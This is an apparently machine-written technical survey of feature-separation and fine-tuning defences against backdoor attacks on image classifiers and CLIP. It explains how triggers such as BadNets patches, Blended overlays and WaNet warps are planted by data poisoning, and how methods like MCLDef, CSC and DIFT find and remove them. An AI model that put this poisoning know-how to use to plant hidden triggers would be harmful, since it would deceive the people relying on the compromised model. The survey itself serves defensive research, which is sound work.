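# Feature-separation defences against backdoor attacks during fine-tuning of neural networks

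## What a backdoor is and what it means to separate features

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network during training that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary data does not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who outsources the training of a network or builds on a published one takes this risk, because the weights contain no readable record of the training data.

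A common repair is fine-tuning, which continues training from the weights of the backdoored network (the original model) on a small set of data that the defender trusts. Feature-separation defences add a term that rewards distance to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Some methods push the features of triggered inputs away from those of clean inputs, where a feature is the vector that a network computes for an input at some layer. Others push the repaired model away from the original model, or the score of the attacked class away from the scores of the other classes.

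### Planting and measuring a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked with a network that finds American road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. In this kind of attack, called data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, and ordinary training then teaches the network to associate the square with the wrong label. The yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and "stop", the true class of the altered images, is the source class.

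Three percentages describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the network classifies correctly. It averaged 89.3% across the classes, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, a gap too small to reveal the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class, which was 90.3% for stop signs with the yellow square. Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their source class. Here it was at most 9.7%, and lower if the network classified any of the remaining stop signs as warning signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

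ASR and triggered accuracy measure different things about a repair. If a repaired network called every stickered stop sign a warning sign, its ASR would be zero, but its triggered accuracy would also be zero, so the repair would have failed. Even a successful repair is unlikely to bring triggered accuracy all the way back to clean accuracy, because a sticker makes a sign somewhat harder to recognise. In a second experiment by Gu and colleagues, a network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly but only 82.0% of signs with the yellow square.

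If the test set includes images that already belong to the target class, even a network that classifies every image correctly will have an ASR above zero. With ten equally large classes, its ASR would be 10%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, remove such images before computing ASR. Low ASR figures from papers with different conventions are therefore not strictly comparable.

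The poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 poisoned photographs to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, less than one in ten thousand, and reached an ASR above 90%. The road-sign attack changes the labels of the poisoned images, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call dirty-label poisoning in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the images, and their labels stay plausible.

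Four attacks recur in tests of the defences:

- BadNets places a small fixed patch on the image, like the yellow square.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a trigger picture k faintly into the whole image x, as αk + (1 − α)x. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of 255 becomes 131.
- WaNet bends the image with a small, smooth warp that people hardly notice, as Nguyen and Tran describe in *WaNet* (2021).
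- BadCLIP attacks CLIP, a model whose two encoders map images and captions to vectors in one shared space; the attacker optimises the trigger patch against the model itself.

Papers on these defences often support their numbers with t-SNE plots, which lay out high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and try to keep near neighbours close together. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) plots the features of clean images together with those of the same images carrying a trigger. Two disjoint clusters mean that the network still treats triggered images differently, and a thorough mixture indicates that the backdoor has gone. The interpretation depends on which clean images are plotted. It is a good sign for the defender if the triggered cluster has separated from clean images of the target class, but a bad sign if it stays separate from the clean versions of the same images.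 Distances between far-apart clusters also mean little in t-SNE, so the plots can support a measured attack success rate but cannot replace it.

### Why fine-tuning on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the network on clean, correctly labelled data and hope that the backdoor fades. The last layer of a classifier shows why it often does not. This layer multiplies each feature f_j(x) by a weight w_cj and adds the products up to give the logit, or raw score, of class c. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_c. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to one of these weights is

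∂L/∂w_cj = (p_c − y_c) · f_j(x),

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Suppose now that feature j responds only to the trigger. Then f_j(x) = 0 on every clean image, the gradient is zero, and the weight that carries the trigger's signal to the target class stays where the attacker's data put it. Such features do occur. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network that fired when the trigger was present and stayed silent otherwise.

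The factor (p_c − y_c) is also small for most clean images, because a backdoored network has high clean accuracy and its predicted probabilities are already close to the correct labels.

Researchers have proposed both explanations. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found that prompt tuning, which trains a few added vectors while CLIP's weights stay frozen, does not protect the model by itself. They emphasise the missing trigger, arguing that the prompts cannot learn what to suppress because clean samples contain no trigger feature. Zhu and colleagues focus instead on the good fit. They took a network with a Blended backdoor, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 with 10% of the examples poisoned, and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. ASR fell from 97.71% to 82.22%,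 and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%.

Zhu and colleagues' t-SNE plot of the fine-tuned network shows the triggered images still clustered together. A possible reason is that the weights changed little because the gradients were small. On the first batch of fine-tuning, the gradient norms of all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer were very small, and they were no larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. More clean data helped only slowly, and ASR was still 77.20% when the clean set was doubled to 10% of the training data.

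Their own remedy, FT-SAM, fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation. Each step first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the clean loss most, within a budget that lets larger weights move further. It then updates the real weights using the gradient computed at the shifted point. In the same experiment, ASR fell to 4.91% with clean accuracy at 92.44%, and in the plot the triggered points were scattered among the features of benign images. The result shows that clean data alone can suffice when the training procedure forces the weights to move, and several separation methods build on this idea. It does not show that a separation term is necessary, because FT-SAM has none.

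Plain fine-tuning can still work against some attacks. In the same series of tests, it reduced ASR from 93.79% to 1.70% for BadNets and from 98.90% to 1.26% for WaNet. The gradient argument above assumes a feature that does not activate at all on clean images, but features in real networks are not fully separate. They share weights in the earlier layers, so changes that the clean data cause there can disturb the response to the trigger. The size of this effect seems to vary a good deal with the attack, so a defender who does not know the attack cannot rely on it.

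### The general loss and what it pushes apart

Separation methods give training a second reason to change the network. Their losses share one form:

total loss = task loss + λ × separation term.

The task loss is the ordinary loss on clean data, which protects clean accuracy. The separation term decreases as the chosen things move further apart, so it may be a negative distance or a positive similarity. The separation weight λ sets how much increase in task loss training will accept for a given decrease in the separation term. Where training settles, the gradient of the task loss and λ times the gradient of the separation term cancel each other. If the network can increase the distance without raising the task loss, training can make that change. Otherwise, the network ends up with a somewhat higher clean loss than it could have had, and a larger λ makes this increase larger.

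What the term pushes apart differs from method to method, and so does what the defender must have in hand.

One option is to push the features of triggered inputs away from those of clean inputs. This acts directly on the response to the trigger, but it requires real or reconstructed triggered examples. Increasing the distance also does not determine where the triggered features end up. The attack success rate (ASR) falls if they leave the region of the target class, but whether the model then assigns the triggered images to their source class depends on the rest of the loss. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that, at low poisoning rates, triggered features can be tangled with clean features in the target class's region.

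A defender without any triggered examples can instead push the repaired model away from the original. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original, passes the same clean input through both networks, and penalises similarity between the two results. Zhang and colleagues add the mean cosine similarity between the new and old features to the task loss. Singh and colleagues subtract the squared distance between the new and old embeddings, which are the feature vectors an encoder outputs. Min and colleagues compare weights rather than features, and penalise the inner product between the new and old classifier weights. None of these terms uses information about the trigger. All three methods rely on the assumption that the backdoor is more fragile than the network's ordinary skills, so that a large enough change breaks the backdoor while the task loss restores the skills.

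A defence can also separate class scores. The term then pushes the logit of the target class away from the other logits on clean inputs, for example by requiring a clean stop sign to score much higher for "stop" than for the target class "speed limit". The trigger then has to shift the scores further to change the prediction. This needs no triggered examples either, but the defender has to know the target class, guess it, or treat every class as a possible target.

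Despite the name "separation", methods that work on clean data alone bring the features of the clean and triggered versions of an image closer together when they succeed. In the original model, a stop sign with a yellow square has features close to those of speed-limit signs and far from those of the same sign without the square. If the defender succeeds by moving the model away from its original state, or by widening the score gap, the model again classifies the sign with the square as a stop sign, and its features rejoin those of its source class. This is why Singh and colleagues count a mixed t-SNE plot as a success. Zhang and colleagues use the cosine similarity between an image's features and those of its perturbed version as a proxy for robustness, with higher values counting as better.

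### Distance and cosine

Some papers state their separation term as a distance and others as a cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1 the two carry the same information. Let u and v be unit vectors, so that u·u = v·v = 1 and the inner product u·v equals the cosine of the angle between them. Then

‖u − v‖² = u·u − 2u·v + v·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

If u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the identity gives a squared distance of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Direct calculation gives the same result, since u − v = (0.4, −0.8) and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. The squared distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 2 at a right angle and 4 for opposite directions, so a term built on it cannot grow without limit. The identity also holds for averages over a batch of images, and Singh and colleagues use it in that form.

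For unit-length vectors, subtracting λ times the squared distance from the loss is the same, up to a constant, as adding 2λ times the cosine. A separation weight of 1 in a paper that uses squared distances is therefore equivalent to a weight of 2 in a paper that uses cosines, other things being equal. If vector lengths can vary, this equivalence fails, and the network can increase a distance or make an inner product more negative just by lengthening a vector. Min and colleagues guard against this by fixing the norm of the classifier weights.

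A repaired model's features can lie far from the original model's even as its clean and triggered features draw together. Suppose the original model places a clean stop sign at 0° on the unit circle and the same sign with its sticker at 80°. After repair, the clean sign is at 60° and the stickered sign at 65°. The clean feature has moved by a squared distance of 1, while the squared distance between the clean and stickered signs has shrunk from 1.65 to about 0.01.

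The reasoning behind these defences has a weakness, because features can move far from those of the original model while the backdoor remains. In the same example, training could instead have rotated every feature by 60°, including that of the stickered sign, and rotated the classifier's weight vectors with them. The clean feature would again have moved by a squared distance of 1, but every prediction would be unchanged, including those the backdoor causes. In CLIP, reversing the sign of every image and caption embedding moves each one to the maximum squared distance of 4 from its original, yet leaves every inner product between an image and a caption unchanged, including the one between a triggered image and the caption of the target class. The defence therefore works only if training moves the features in some way other than such a rotation, and the only way to find out is to measure ASR.

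### Margins

A separation term without a limit keeps pushing after the distance has done its work, at the expense of the task loss. Many methods therefore set a margin m, the distance or score gap at which the push stops. The standard device is the hinge:

separation term = max(0, m − D),

where D is the distance. With m = 1, a distance of 0.8 gives a term of 0.2, and any distance of 1 or more gives zero. Below the margin the term falls by one unit for each unit of distance gained. Beyond it the slope is zero, and only the task loss acts on the network.

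For class scores the hinge takes the gap between two logits as its D. Write z_s for the logit of the correct class on a clean image and z_t for the logit of the target class:

separation term = max(0, m − (z_s − z_t)).

If z_s = 7, z_t = 5 and m = 3, the gap is 2 and the term equals 1. Gradient descent then raises z_s and lowers z_t until the gap reaches 3.

Singh and colleagues use a cap instead of a hinge. When the squared distance is at or below a threshold, they subtract it from the loss; above the threshold, they leave it out. This loss jumps at the threshold, but its slope on either side is the same as that of a hinge on the same quantity, and gradient descent uses only the slope.

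It matters more whether the margin applies to each image or to the average of a batch. If one image has moved by a distance of 2 and another has not moved, their average distance is 1, which satisfies a margin of 1. A hinge on the average would then stop pushing both images, while a hinge on each image would keep pushing the second.

### No push from a standing start

Cosine terms have an awkward property at the very point where many repairs begin. Write û and v̂ for the vectors u and v divided by their lengths, and c for the cosine û·v̂. To see how c changes with u, differentiate u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) by the quotient rule:

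∇c = v / (‖u‖‖v‖) − (u·v) u / (‖u‖³‖v‖) = (v̂ − c û) / ‖u‖.

The vector v̂ − c û is the part of v̂ perpendicular to u. Its squared length is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so the gradient has length √(1 − c²) / ‖u‖, which is the sine of the angle between u and v, divided by the length of u. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient is (0, 0.8), and gradient descent on the cosine turns u away from v. When u and v are aligned, c = 1 and the gradient is zero.

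A defender who starts with an exact copy of the original model is in this position. The copy and the original produce identical features on any clean input, provided that random elements such as dropout are the same in both. Every cosine is therefore 1, and by the chain rule the gradient of the separation term with respect to every weight is zero, however large λ is. Squared distance has the same problem, because the gradient of ‖u − v‖² is 2(u − v), which is zero when u = v.

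The copy does not stay stuck, because exact alignment maximises the cosine and gradient descent moves away from a maximum after any small disturbance. If one treats u as a unit vector that descent can turn freely, a small angle grows at each step by a factor of about 1 + ηλ, where η is the step size. With ηλ = 0.01, an angle of a thousandth of a radian takes roughly 700 steps to reach one radian. The first disturbance has to come from outside the cosine term. The task loss can supply it, since its gradient on a batch of clean data is small but seldom exactly zero. Some methods avoid the problem by not starting from a copy. Min and colleagues give the classifier fresh random weights, and Zhang and colleagues insert new trainable vectors into the image encoder, which change its features from the start.

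A hinge on class scores has no such flat spot, since its slope with respect to the logits is the same at every gap below the margin m. The hinge can still be zero from the first step, because the backdoored model classifies clean images well and its gap between the correct class and the target class may already exceed m on most of them. The margin therefore has to be wider than the model's existing gap.

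## Using real or reconstructed poisoned examples

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues isolated the 1% of training examples with the lowest loss early in training, because networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. They then made the network unlearn these examples by increasing its loss on them while it continued to learn the rest.

Poisoned examples are hard for a defender to obtain. A defender with only the trained network must reconstruct the trigger, while one with the training data must find the poisoned images in it.

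### Reconstructing the trigger

Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, developed a method called MCLDef for a defender who has a backdoored classifier and a small clean dataset. It begins with a search for a trigger that would produce the backdoor's behaviour, using a procedure from an earlier defence, Neural Cleanse. The search turns a clean image x into a triggered image x̂:

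x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where Δ is a pattern, m is a mask and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the image, and where it is 0, the image shows through.

The weights of the backdoored network f stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts Δ and m to minimise

Σ L(f(x̂), y_t) + μ|m|,

where the sum runs over the clean images, L is the cross-entropy loss, y_t is the target class and |m| is the size of the mask. The first part is small when the pattern sends nearly every image to the target class. The second part penalises large masks, with μ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Without it, the search could cover every image with a picture of the target class, and the network's answer would then be correct and reveal nothing about the backdoor.

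The search needs the target class as an input. Yue and colleagues assume that some other method has already detected it.

### The contrastive loss

MCLDef then fine-tunes a copy of the network. For each clean image and its triggered version, it uses three feature vectors from the layer before the classifier:

- z is the repaired model's feature for the triggered image.
- z_cle is the original model's feature for the clean image.
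- z_poi is the original model's feature for the triggered image.

Training pulls the positive pair, z and z_cle, together and pushes the negative pair, z and z_poi, apart. For a stop sign with a yellow square sticker, the repaired model's feature should move away from where the original model put the stickered sign and towards where it put the same sign without the sticker. The loss therefore moves the triggered feature towards its source class as well as away from its old position.

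There is some evidence that the network retains the information needed for this. In t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 networks with three dirty-label backdoors, Yue and colleagues found that the triggered images formed their own cluster, with ten subclusters matching the ten classes of the clean images, so the networks still encoded what each image showed apart from the trigger.

For one triggered image, the loss is

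ℓ = −log [ exp(s_cle/τ) / (exp(s_cle/τ) + exp(s_poi/τ)) ],

where s_cle is the cosine similarity of z and z_cle, s_poi is that of z and z_poi, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its numerator gives a simpler form:

ℓ = log(1 + exp((s_poi − s_cle)/τ)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. It behaves like a smoothed hinge but never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the two similarities apart however large the margin becomes.

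The similarities in this example are invented. Suppose the original model's features for the clean and triggered versions of an image have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and τ = 0.5, the default in MCLDef.

| Position of the repaired model's triggered feature | s_cle | s_poi | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of fine-tuning | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Same direction as the clean feature | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
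| Direction with the lowest loss | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.08 |

At the start, the repaired model is an exact copy of the original, so z equals z_poi and their cosine is 1. Any cosine term between a model and its copy has zero gradient at this point, so the negative pair alone would not change the feature. Fine-tuning can still move it from the first step because z and z_cle point in different directions, which gives the positive pair a nonzero gradient.

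The last row shows a drawback of the formula. If training could turn the feature z freely for long enough, the negative pair would push it past the clean feature z_cle. This is because the difference s_cle − s_poi is largest when z points along the unit vector of z_cle minus the unit vector of z_poi, and in the example this direction lies about 51° beyond z_cle.

Yue and colleagues found that MCLDef's clean accuracy fell when they increased the clean set to 20% of the training data. They attributed this to negative pairs distorting the clusters of clean images. Their variant MCLDef+ adds a final stage that minimises −s_cle alone, which is lowest exactly in the direction of the clean feature. This stage raised clean accuracy again, and they recommend it when the clean set is at least 10% of the training data.

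The temperature τ controls how steeply the loss changes with the difference in similarity. In the example, the magnitude of this slope is 1.66 at the start and 0.34 once the triggered feature points in the same direction as the clean one. With τ = 0.1, the values are about 10 and 0.003, so a low temperature makes the slope very large at first and almost zero once the features align. In tests by Yue and colleagues, lower temperatures gave a lower ASR but sometimes reduced clean accuracy considerably, possibly because the early steps were so large.

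MCLDef also departs from the general form, a task loss plus a separation term, by having no task loss. Clean images pass only through the original model, which supplies fixed targets, and the final classification layer receives no gradient from the contrastive loss. The loss does not directly require the repaired model to keep its features for clean images. The repaired model stays accurate on clean images only if it learns to ignore the trigger without much change to how it processes everything else.

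### What MCLDef achieved, and what a wrong trigger does

Yue and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with a clean set of 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. Trojan is a patch attack whose original version generates the trigger by inverting a network. CL and Sig are clean-label attacks. CL makes images harder to recognise and then adds a patch to them, while Sig overlays faint sinusoidal stripes on the whole image.

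| Attack | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after MCLDef | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after MCLDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.64 | 12.78 | 2.22 | 83.01 | 82.19 |
| Trojan | 99.38 | 17.13 | 2.62 | 82.84 | 82.04 |
| Blend | 98.98 | 2.51 | 2.12 | 84.20 | 83.98 |
| CL | 95.47 | 6.70 | 0.24 | 86.44 | 83.97 |
| Sig | 99.03 | 68.17 | 3.56 | 84.64 | 73.81 |

The paper's headline claim is that its defence reduces ASR by up to 95.79% compared with the best earlier defence. This is a relative reduction for the CL attack, where ASR is 5.71% with the earlier defence and 0.24% with the paper's, a difference of about five and a half percentage points.

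Comparing the contrastive loss with Neural Cleanse's own unlearning step is a fairer test, because both use the same reconstruction method. On the road-sign dataset GTSRB with a BadNets backdoor, Neural Cleanse reached an ASR of 0.68% and MCLDef 0.92%, so the contrastive loss removed slightly less of the backdoor. But clean accuracy was 96.32% with MCLDef and 92.31% with Neural Cleanse. Much of the benefit of pulling triggered features towards clean ones therefore seems to come from preserving accuracy on clean inputs.

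Yue and colleagues measured ASR and clean accuracy but not triggered accuracy. Their evidence that triggered images return to their source classes comes from t-SNE plots. After a BadNets attack, MCLDef left fewer triggered points outside the clean clusters than the other defences did.

In the Sig row, ASR still fell to 3.56%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost eleven points, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the reconstructed trigger. When they supplied the real trigger, ASR was 0% and clean accuracy was 81.92%. Sig's stripes cover the whole image, whereas the mask penalty favours small patterns, so the search probably found a different pattern that also drives the network towards the target class. If that pattern contains ordinary features of the class, MCLDef trains the network to ignore features it needs.

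A badly reconstructed trigger can make the defence worse than plain fine-tuning, which uses no trigger. In another test, on backdoored networks trained with randomly cropped and flipped images, plain fine-tuning against Sig gave an ASR of 2.59% and clean accuracy of 82.86%, compared with 7.92% and 73.27% for MCLDef.

The reconstruction matters less for small patches. With the real BadNets trigger, ASR was 0.66%, compared with 2.22% with the reconstructed one, and clean accuracy was about one point higher. The reconstruction also needs enough clean images. With a clean set of only 1%, MCLDef still reduced ASR sharply but lost clean accuracy. Some other defences reconstruct the trigger's effect inside the network instead of searching for a pixel pattern.

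A reconstructed trigger can also help widen the gap between clean and triggered features. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* treats two clean features as a positive pair and a clean and a triggered feature as a negative pair, so training pushes the triggered features further from the clean ones. The method uses this separation only to find the neurons whose responses to the two kinds of pair differ most, then repairs the network by removing them.

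### Finding poisoned images with CSC

*CSC* (Cluster Segregation Concealment; Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who controls the training and holds the entire training set, but does not know how much of it is poisoned. Its premise is that the trigger predicts the target class so strongly that poisoned images form their own cluster within the first few epochs.

The network trains normally for 100 epochs. After each of the first ten, CSC computes the features of every training image at the second-to-last layer, reduces their dimensions with t-SNE, and clusters the resulting points with DBSCAN.

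DBSCAN groups points by density. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, including itself, lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and points that are not within ε of any core point are outliers. The user does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, but *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) explains that the result depends on ε and minPts, and that suitable values vary with the problem.

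Shi and colleagues chose ε = 3 by comparing the precision and recall of several values on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Varying minPts between 10 and 70 made little difference. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot choose ε this way. ε is also a distance on a t-SNE map, and such distances have no fixed relation to distances between the original features.

Clustering can isolate the poisoned points without revealing which clusters contain them, a difficulty that *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) also describes. CSC judges each cluster by its class diversity and density. Shi and colleagues define a cluster as suspicious if it is not the largest and contains either a single class or all the classes, so the density test compares only cluster sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, they define every cluster except the largest as suspicious.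 CSC treats an image as poisoned if it falls in a suspicious cluster in any of the ten epochs.

For each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, at least 98.2% of the images the search flagged were poisoned (precision). The search found between 94.2% and 100% of the poisoned images (recall) for nine of the attacks, and 84.6% for Adap-Blend, which uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time and gives only some of its altered images the target label.

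### The virtual class

After ordinary training on a dataset with n classes, CSC relabels the flagged images as class n + 1, a virtual class that matches no real category. It then freezes the layers that compute features and retrains only the final classification layer for ten epochs, using cross-entropy on the clean and relabelled images together. The idea has a precedent in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023), where Liu used a non-adversarial backdoor to counter the attacker's.

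The gradient of the final layer explains why such a short retraining can work. Clean images do not activate a feature that responds only to the trigger, so they produce no gradient for its final-layer weights, but a relabelled image does activate it. If the feature's value is 2 and the network assigns the target class a probability of 0.99, the gradient for the weight between them is (0.99 − 0) × 2 = 1.98, and gradient descent reduces that weight. It also increases the weight from the feature to the virtual class. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore separates the trigger from the target class without a distance term.

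Shi and colleagues report the following averages for a ResNet-18 network, in percent. "Before" means training without a defence.

| Dataset | Attacks tested | ASR before | ASR after CSC | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after CSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.55 | 0.02 | 94.66 | 94.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 98.13 | 0.01 | 74.44 | 73.83 |
| GTSRB | 8 | 98.67 | 0.19 | 97.24 | 96.59 |
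| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 96.88 | 0.06 | 87.17 | 86.84 |

The paper reports twelve attacks but names only eleven, and its text gives the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 as 1.18 points, whereas the averages differ by 0.61. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion. CSC also kept the average ASR on CIFAR-10 below 0.02% in a separate test with four attacks at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Relabelling preserved clean accuracy much better than unlearning did. Shi and colleagues applied both to the images that CSC had flagged for four attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy averaged 95.03% with relabelling and 74.74% with unlearning, and unlearning reduced it to 49.62% for the Sig attack. Unlearning trains the network to increase its loss on the flagged images. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the network can keep increasing this loss while its other abilities deteriorate. Relabelling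 instead assigns the flagged images to a virtual class, which is a target the network can reach.

When the defence works as intended, the network assigns a stop sign with a yellow square to class n + 1. The ASR is then near zero because the attacker no longer controls the answer, but the answer is still wrong, so triggered accuracy should also be close to zero. Shi and colleagues do not report triggered accuracy.

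This may be good enough where a system can refuse an input or pass it to a person, since the virtual class then serves as an alarm. But a vehicle that has to respond to the stop sign needs the source class. Ignoring the virtual class and taking the next-highest score may not recover it, because the frozen layers still compute the features that once let the trigger override the rest of the image. MCLDef is at least designed to recover the source class, since its loss pulls the features of each triggered image towards those of its clean version.

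### Spreading out dense samples in contrastive learning

The virtual class requires labelled training data. Contrastive learning instead uses unlabelled images, training an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and, in many versions, different features to different images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, adapted the search for poisoned examples to this setting. In the attacks they consider, the attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class and inserts them into the training data. A classifier later built on the encoder then assigns triggered inputs to that class.

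DIFT (Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning) relies on the features of poisoned images lying unusually close together. It measures the density around each feature as 1/d_k, where d_k is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and selects the images in the densest regions as candidates. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so DIFT compares the candidates with ten trusted clean images per class. A clean candidate should be close to the trusted images of at least one class, while a poisoned one tends to be far from them all.

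DIFT repeats this test over several epochs and keeps only the candidates that pass every time, until the set stops changing. It then uses label spreading, an algorithm that passes a label from known points to similar ones, to find poisoned images that the strict test missed.

Fine-tuning uses only the images identified as poisoned. With x_i as the feature of the i-th of n such images, the loss is

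L = −[1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} √(‖x_i − x_j‖² + ε) + (λ/n) Σ_i ‖x_i‖²,

where ε is a small constant for numerical stability. The first part is the separation term, and it pushes the poisoned features away from one another. It contains no clean features, so it breaks up the dense cluster without specifying where the images should go.

The second part, a penalty on feature length weighted here by λ, stops the features from growing without limit. For two poisoned features at opposite points, each at a distance r from the origin, the loss without ε is −2r + λr², which is lowest at r = 1/λ. The penalty therefore limits their separation, as a margin would, but it acts on the lengths of the features rather than the distance between them. After this step, ordinary contrastive training resumes on the remaining images with the learning rate reset.

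The CTRL attack hides its trigger in particular frequencies of the image. DIFT reduced CTRL's ASR from 99.0% to 2.0% on CIFAR-10 with an encoder trained using SimCLR, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. An earlier defence that filters the data with DBSCAN and retrains the encoder left an ASR of 47.4%. The separation step was essential, since DIFT without fine-tuning left an ASR of 86.4%. Removing the poisoned images from further training evidently does little to erase what the encoder has already learned.

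### Missed poison and false alarms

A search for poisoned images can miss some of them or flag clean images, and the harm from each kind of error depends on how the defender uses the flagged set.

Li and colleagues isolate very few images so that most of them are poisoned. When they isolated more, the attack success rate fell further, but so did clean accuracy, because the network also unlearned clean examples. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where every isolated image is clean, isolating 1% of the images reduced accuracy from 89.12% to 88.41%.

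The unlearning step can tolerate many missed poisoned images, but its tolerance is limited. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, so that at least 98% of the poisoned images stayed in the ordinary training set, ASR was 4.98% for BadNets and 27.28% for Blend. At a poisoning rate of 70%, ASR was 5.02% for BadNets but 62.28% for Blend. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers mixed into the whole image are harder to isolate and unlearn because clean images can contain similar patterns.

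Missing some poisoned images does little harm to CSC as long as the search finds the large majority. Recall for Adap-Blend was 84.6%. If 5,000 images were poisoned, 4,230 images with the trigger would receive the virtual label and 770 would keep the labels the attacker left on them. The final layer would be trained on more than five images that link the trigger to the virtual class for every one that does not, which probably explains why ASR for Adap-Blend was still 0.0%. Deleting the flagged images and retraining would be riskier, because the missed images would be the only training examples with the trigger, and Li and colleagues note that some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

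When CSC wrongly flags clean images as poisoned, it trains the final layer to send ordinary images to the virtual class, where they count as errors. The damage was limited on the four unpoisoned datasets tested. The largest drop in clean accuracy was on GTSRB, from 98.34% to 97.24%, while accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

In DIFT, missing poisoned images is a more serious problem than flagging clean ones. Recall was low before label spreading, and encoders trained without that step kept a high ASR. Label spreading sometimes reduced precision, so some clean images were pushed apart in fine-tuning and left out of later training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable because there are few such images relative to the training set. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100. The earlier method of filtering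 and retraining lost about as much there, so the separation step is not obviously the cause.

All of these searches rely on poisoned examples standing out. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* points out that they can lie within the distribution of clean images, where an outlier test may miss them.

A rule that flags only the smaller cluster within a class could fail even when the poisoned images form a distinct cluster, because that cluster may not be the smaller one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the poisoned fraction of a class as p/(q + p), where q is the class's share of the data and p is the share the attacker adds as poisoned images. For CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, this is 0.1/0.2, so half of the target class is poisoned.

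CSC clusters the whole dataset at once, so a poisoned cluster of this size is relatively small if the clean images form one large cluster. If the clean images instead formed a separate cluster for each class, the poisoned cluster would be at least as large as any of them. CSC might then exempt it as the largest cluster and flag the clean clusters, each of which contains a single class. Shi and colleagues measured high precision, which suggests that this did not happen in their tests, presumably because clean classes are not yet well separated in the first ten epochs.

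A mistake in even one epoch would contaminate CSC's result, because CSC combines the suspicious clusters from all ten epochs and never removes an image once it has been flagged. DIFT keeps only the candidates that recur, which would discard a mistake confined to one epoch. But this also discards poisoned images that fail the test even once, so DIFT has to search for them again with label spreading.

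## Moving weights away from the original model

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) and Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) push weights near the network's output away from their original values, and rely on the ordinary loss on clean data to change the features too. The defender needs only the backdoored network and a small set of clean, labelled data. Neither method uses real or reconstructed triggered images, so neither depends on reconstructing them accurately or finding every poisoned image.

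### Tangled features at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues developed FST after finding that plain fine-tuning of the whole network and linear probing both fail when the attacker has poisoned only a little of the training data. Linear probing freezes the layers that compute features and retrains only the final classification layer. The team tested both methods on CIFAR-10 networks with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Besides BadNets and Blended, they used SSBA, which hides a faint trigger that differs from image to image, and LC, a clean-label attack.

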